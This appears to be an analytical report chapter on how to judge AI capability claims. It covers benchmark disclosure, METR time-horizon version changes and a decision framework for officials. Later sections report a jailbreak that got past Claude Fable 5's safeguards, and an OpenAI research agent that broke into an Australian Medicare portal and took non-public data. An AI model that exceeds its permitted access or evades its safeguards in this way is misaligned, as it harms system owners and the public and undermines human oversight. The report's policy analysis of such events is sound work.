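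Bloom chose the problems in advance, and five models tried them with the same $300 limit per problem. The models worked offline but could search a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program called Comparator checked each proof on a separate system that the model couldn't alter. Comparator accepted only proofs of the exact conjecture or its negation, without extra assumptions.

Epoch published the scores of the four models that solved nothing beside GPT-6 Astra's two solutions. It also disclosed the extra attempts that brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures produced no solutions. A report of "five famous problems solved" would have been true, but readers would have badly underestimated the cost.

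Epoch also made a mistake and disclosed it. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 spent as much as $572. In one of them, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a true cost of $405. Counting that solution would have raised the score from 3% to 4%. Epoch recalculated every cost and moved the solution to the list of extra attempts. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had paced its work using a budget display that overstated how much money was left. Epoch explains this in a footnote too, so readers can decide how much it matters.

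Each rule in these two benchmarks makes a particular kind of revision less likely.

| Rule | Revision it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The evaluators run the systems themselves | Someone learns later that people steered the AI |
| They choose the problems first and publish failures | The success rate falls when the number of attempts comes out |
| Specialists or a computer check every answer | The announcer withdraws a wrong proof |
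| The problems are unpublished or still open | Someone finds the solution in an old paper |
| Every attempt has a disclosed budget and harness | Outsiders get a lower score and can't tell why, as happened with o3 |
| Extra attempts stay out of the score | A lucky best result shrinks when someone repeats the test |

The rule about open problems is the least reliable, because a problem's status can be wrong or change. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe rechecking an earlier 90-item version of their benchmark. They removed two supposedly solved items, one because the answer was already in the literature and one because somebody had refuted the solution. They also found that four "open" problems had been solved in 2026.

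Their tests also show why evaluators should disclose what an AI could look up. Without outside sources, seven AI agents each solved between 0 and 7 of 40 recently solved problems. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27, but the agents nearly always succeeded by fetching the published solution.

### When the test itself changes

Even an honest, well-documented score can become misleading when evaluators replace the test. Evaluators who track progress over several years have to replace their tests because models eventually solve most of the old tasks.

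The best-known example is the time horizon, which the research organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since models are often much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

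To estimate a horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates the time if nobody has a reliable result. The model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one-half.

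In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of the test with version 1.1, which changed the horizons measured for the same models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also switched the software it used to run the tests, but this had a fairly small effect.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
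| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR considers the new set of tasks better, mainly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. The new figures generally fall within the old margins of error, which were very wide.

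### How a splice distorts a trend

The danger comes from putting figures from both versions on one chart. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists release dates of April 16, 2025, for o3 and August 7 for GPT-5, 113 days apart. If the horizon grew steadily between them, its doubling time in days is 113 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to o3's.

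| o3 | GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 94 minutes (1.0) | 138 minutes (1.0) | 204 days |
| 121 minutes (1.1) | 214 minutes (1.1) | 137 days |
| 94 minutes (1.0) | 214 minutes (1.1) | 95 days |
| 121 minutes (1.1) | 138 minutes (1.0) | 596 days |

METR published every number in the first two columns. Someone who took o3 from an old chart and GPT-5 from a new one would conclude that progress was more than twice as fast as version 1.0 showed. Taking o3 from the new chart and GPT-5 from the old one would make progress seem to have almost stopped. Two models are far too few for a real trend, and the error would matter less in a longer series, but combining results from different versions near the end of a chart can still make a change in the test look like a change in AI.

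This mistake is easy to make because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. METR itself combined the two versions to cover the years before 2023, but labeled the result a hybrid and marked the older points on the chart. It also published a comparison limited to models since 2023, for which it had data from both versions. In that comparison, the doubling time was 165 days under version 1.0 and 131 days under version 1.1.

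Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a single percentage adjustment could convert version 1.0 horizons to version 1.1. If every horizon had changed by the same percentage, a plot of the new figures against the old ones on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. For seven systems measured under both versions, Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with twice another's horizon under version 1.0 would have about 2.3 times its horizon under version 1.1. The newer version therefore widens the differences between weak and strong models, so no single percentage adjustment can convert one set of figures to the other.

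The slope also fits METR's trend figures fairly well. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137, close to the 131 that METR reported. But seven systems is a small sample, and the exact slope depends on which ones an analyst includes. The seven models for which METR's announcement lists both figures give a slope of about 1.26. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 shared systems. Evaluators who plan to change a test should therefore keep enough old models available to run on the new one.

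Costa's audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative events, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon program. These measurements are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them. Forecasters shouldn't count them as 52 independent confirmations of the same trend.

The 73% figure is itself easy to misquote. Costa worked alone and selected the 62 AI systems in the audit, which is explicitly a sample rather than a census. The percentage describes the evidence Costa collected, and another author could have included more tests from elsewhere.

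Even within one version, the horizon depends on how analysts treat the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Forecasters can therefore trust the trend more than any one model's horizon, provided the tasks stay the same.

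The unit can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR said in January 2026 that it expected to make more changes to its evaluations as models improved, so splicing results from different versions will remain a risk. Forecasters shouldn't compare a later version's doubling time with version 1.1's 131 days unless METR has run some of the same models on both versions.

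### What to publish

An evaluator can put most of the necessary information in a short table at the top of the report. This example table uses GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath Erdős.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 68 conjectures, one attempt each, 2 solved |
| Human help | None during the attempts |
| Harness | Published code, offline papers, no internet |
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours per attempt, with costs corrected afterward |
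| Version | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra; problems open as of August 2026 |
| Unresolved checks | More expert review of 18 Lean statements; how new the ideas in the proofs are |
| Correction log | Date, reason, and old and new figures for each change |

Even this denominator needs a note. The 68 conjectures represent 65 numbered problems, because one problem appears as three conjectures and another as two. A later article could correctly give either number, and without a note, readers who see 65 might think Epoch had removed three problems.

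Companies have the most reason to leave out the entry for unresolved checks, but including it makes later changes much less damaging. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it said that AI had translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, that errors might remain and that it was seeking more expert review. If a reviewer finds a mistake, Epoch can fix a benchmark entry it had already marked as uncertain.

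When some evidence has to stay private, the evaluator can at least disclose which conclusions depend on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know where they are relying on METR's judgment.

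A correction log needs more detail than a date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its updates publicly, which is better than editing the page silently. The entry for March 3, 2026, reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR (2026) explains in a longer post that the fitting procedure had included an unintended penalty on steep curves, and that fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The version number stayed at 1.1, so two people could accurately quote different "version 1.1" horizons for the same model.

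A more useful entry would have read: "March 3, 2026, version 1.1.1. We removed an unintended penalty from the curve fitting. The 50% horizons fall by up to 20% for recent models and change less for earlier ones. The table below gives the old and new figures for every model." Anyone who had used the February figures in a forecast could then have replaced the affected numbers in a few minutes.

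## Make policy while a report is still unsettled

Misjudging a report lowers a forecaster's score, but it can lead an official to shut down a useful product or leave a dangerous one running. Officials also have to work with the evidence available at the time. In June 2026 the US government acted about a day after hearing of a problem with an AI model. The Australian government got its first report of an AI agent's break-in 83 days after the break-in.

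### When to act and when to wait

Let p be the probability that a report stands, estimated with the discounts described earlier. Let H be the harm that early action would avoid if the report is right, and C the cost of acting. Acting now is better than doing nothing if

p × H > C

Suppose researchers report that a new public model can help amateurs break into hospital networks, and officials put the probability p that the report is right at 0.3. Suspending the model would avoid $100 million of harm if the report is right, and would cost $20 million either way. The expected benefit is 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, which is more than the cost, so officials should suspend the model even though the report is probably wrong. The same reasoning supports suspension whenever p is above 0.2.

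H counts only the harm that the action would prevent, so it is easy to overestimate. If attackers can get the same help from another model, H may be close to zero even if the report is accurate.

Officials can usually wait for a check as well. Suppose outside testers could settle the matter in a week, and $30 million of the harm would occur during that week. If L is the harm that occurs during the wait, waiting is better than acting now if

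p × L < (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of acting on a false report. Here 9 is less than 14, so officials should wait. A temporary limit, such as blocking only hospital-related requests during the check, might be better still. In the table, the limit has an assumed cost of $2 million and an assumed benefit of $20 million in harm prevented that week.

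| Choice | If the report is right (30%) | If it is wrong (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspend the model now | +$80 million | −$20 million | +$10 million |
| Wait a week, then suspend if confirmed | +$50 million | 0 | +$15 million |
| Limit it for a week, then suspend if confirmed | +$68 million | −$2 million | +$19 million |

These figures are based on a perfect check. If the testers miss a fifth of true reports and confirm a tenth of false ones, the average value of waiting drops to $10.6 million, hardly better than suspending the model at once. With a perfect check and p at 0.7, immediate suspension is the best choice, with an average value of $50 million compared with $47 million for the temporary limit. Officials won't have figures this exact, but they can often tell which side of the inequality is larger.

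Reversible steps suit early evidence. Requesting a company's records or giving outside testers access to its model does little harm if the report is wrong, and both help officials judge whether it is right. A permanent rule costs money every year and is hard to undo once companies and agencies have organized themselves around it. Some permanent rules don't depend on the disputed report, though. Requiring hospitals to install security patches would make sense whether or not the new model was dangerous.

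### The June export controls

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and spoke to the treasury secretary the same day. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

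At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that imposes an export license requirement on one company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that night.

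Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials described their evidence only orally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the order was about Amazon's jailbreak, and argued that other public models could do the same things. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same software flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

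The jailbreak Amazon reported was therefore real, but less important than it first seemed. If Anthropic's tests are right, p was close to 1 and H was small. Anthropic has the most to lose, but it has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

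Officials gave a different account. According to Business Recorder, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that they had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. They may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved, and officials suspected that one of the new organizations had ties to China.

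In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and said the law didn't require one. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

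Outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was mainly worried about foreign access to Mythos 5 or about the jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address a concern about foreign access, and a rule about foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak that would work just as well for an American criminal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and urged it to explain the threat and what would resolve it.

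The government undid the order in stages. On June 26 it let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, so the filter may not have been the deciding factor.

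A quick check was possible. Running Amazon's prompts through other public models should take hours, and Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that it had confirmed other models could do the same. CAISI could have repeated the test over the weekend while Anthropic blocked the technique. That would have been better than a full shutdown unless officials expected serious harm within two or three days or had evidence they haven't disclosed. Checking before release is even better, because L is zero while the public can't use the model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

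The controls lasted 18 days, but their effect on policy lasted longer. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. The government reportedly finished its testing framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still secret in mid-October. That month Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). The order could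 be reversed for Anthropic's customers, but the threat of another remains.

### A report that came 83 days late

A week after the export order, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get private data from a health statistics agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and took public and non-public data.

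| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI or the Australian government, by noticing the break-in |
| OpenAI's record to its email on September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | The Australian government |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. After they found it, officials still weren't sure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public two days later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

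The delay seems to have done little harm this time. The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". But the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and anyone else who found it could have done the same until the government closed the portal. Officials couldn't consider whether the risk justified closing it sooner because they didn't know about the break-in. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about OpenAI models that had got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It didn't yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

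A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the break-in or the nine days inside the government. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), covers companies' reporting duties and how agencies pass warnings upward.

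Some coverage of the government's response also overstated how settled it was. On November 10 The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which treated mandatory reporting as decided. The government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the one on reporting says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that there was no reporting rule or start date. The headline could still prove right, since the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after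 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### How lawmakers used the espionage report

American lawmakers reacted quickly to Anthropic's November 2025 report on AI-assisted espionage. Senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI was "going to destroy us" sooner than people thought unless regulation became a national priority at once. Yann LeCun was replying to Murphy when he complained about dubious studies. Later that month the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify at a December hearing, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

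A hearing is a sensible response to a report like this. It takes few resources, commits nobody to a rule, and lets members ask for missing evidence, such as how Anthropic calculated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A law that applied only to attacks above some percentage of AI involvement would have been a mistake, because nobody outside the company could measure the percentage.

The withdrawn claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks is a harder problem for officials, because withdrawing a paper doesn't remove the articles that repeated its claim. Someone who drafts policy from one of those articles could repeat the figure without seeing the criticism. Officials should therefore trace a figure to its original source and check that the source hasn't been withdrawn.

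### For and against acting early

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that still applies: people can change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it will do, changing it is difficult. The espionage report supports acting early, because a government that waited for agreement on the percentage would still have been waiting a year later, when Britain's cyber agency announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

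The case against acting early is that governments seldom give up a new power, and that acting on a weak report can reward whoever issued it, as LeCun feared in Anthropic's case. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from a lenient one, so governments should have outside experts set the thresholds.

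Alarming reports don't always help the company that issues them, though. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, which gave officials a reason to take any gap in Fable 5's safeguards seriously.

Governments can also discourage the reports they need. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. If companies risk prosecution only when they disclose an incident, some will stop looking for incidents. Penalties should therefore be heavier for late or false reports than for unintended incidents that companies report promptly. This shouldn't excuse recklessness, but governments want companies to search billions of old agent runs and report what they find.

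On balance, the argument for acting early is strong for temporary steps that impose little burden, but weak for permanent ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the June order for lacking a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. A government can set up both before the next emergency.

### Grades, owners, review dates and corrections

Before acting on a report, an agency should grade the evidence for the specific claim its decision depends on. The grades below describe how much people have checked a claim, which is different from p, because an unchecked claim can be very plausible.

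| Grade | Evidence for the claim | Steps it usually supports | Review within |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Only the announcer's word | Request records, arrange a check | 7 days |
| C | One outside expert has examined the evidence | Access for testers, narrow temporary limits | 30 days |
| B | Independent testers have repeated the result | Broader limits with an end date | 6 months |
| A | Several independent checks agree, and experts agree on what they mean | Permanent rules | 2 years |

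The deadlines are suggestions. In an emergency, an agency can impose a temporary limit based on grade D evidence if the expected harm from waiting is large enough, but the limit should expire after a week unless somebody renews it in writing.

1. Write down the claim, its grade, and the finding that would end the measure.
2. Name one official as the owner. This person arranges the check, can demand records, and has no stake in the announcement. Companies should also have a direct contact for the owner, so that warnings don't end up in a public inbox.
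3. Set a review date. If the owner does nothing by then, the measure lapses.
4. Publish the entry, and mark any conclusion that depends on secret evidence.
5. Correct the record. When a claim changes, the owner updates the entry within ten working days, keeps the old version visible, and notifies every agency and committee that received the original.

For the June order, and assuming the jailbreak was the real concern, the entry might have looked like this:

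| Item | Entry for June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The jailbreak gives attackers help that they can't get from other public models |
| Grade | D: the developer disputes it, and no independent tester has compared the models |
| Owner | A named official at CAISI |
| Measure | Anthropic blocks the technique, or suspends Fable 5 if it can't |
| Ends if | CAISI finds that weaker public models can do the same things |
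| Review date | June 19 |
| Correction | CAISI sends its results to everyone who received the original warning |

The grade applies only to the claim in the first row. There was already much stronger evidence that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but the bypass wasn't enough to justify shutting down the model.
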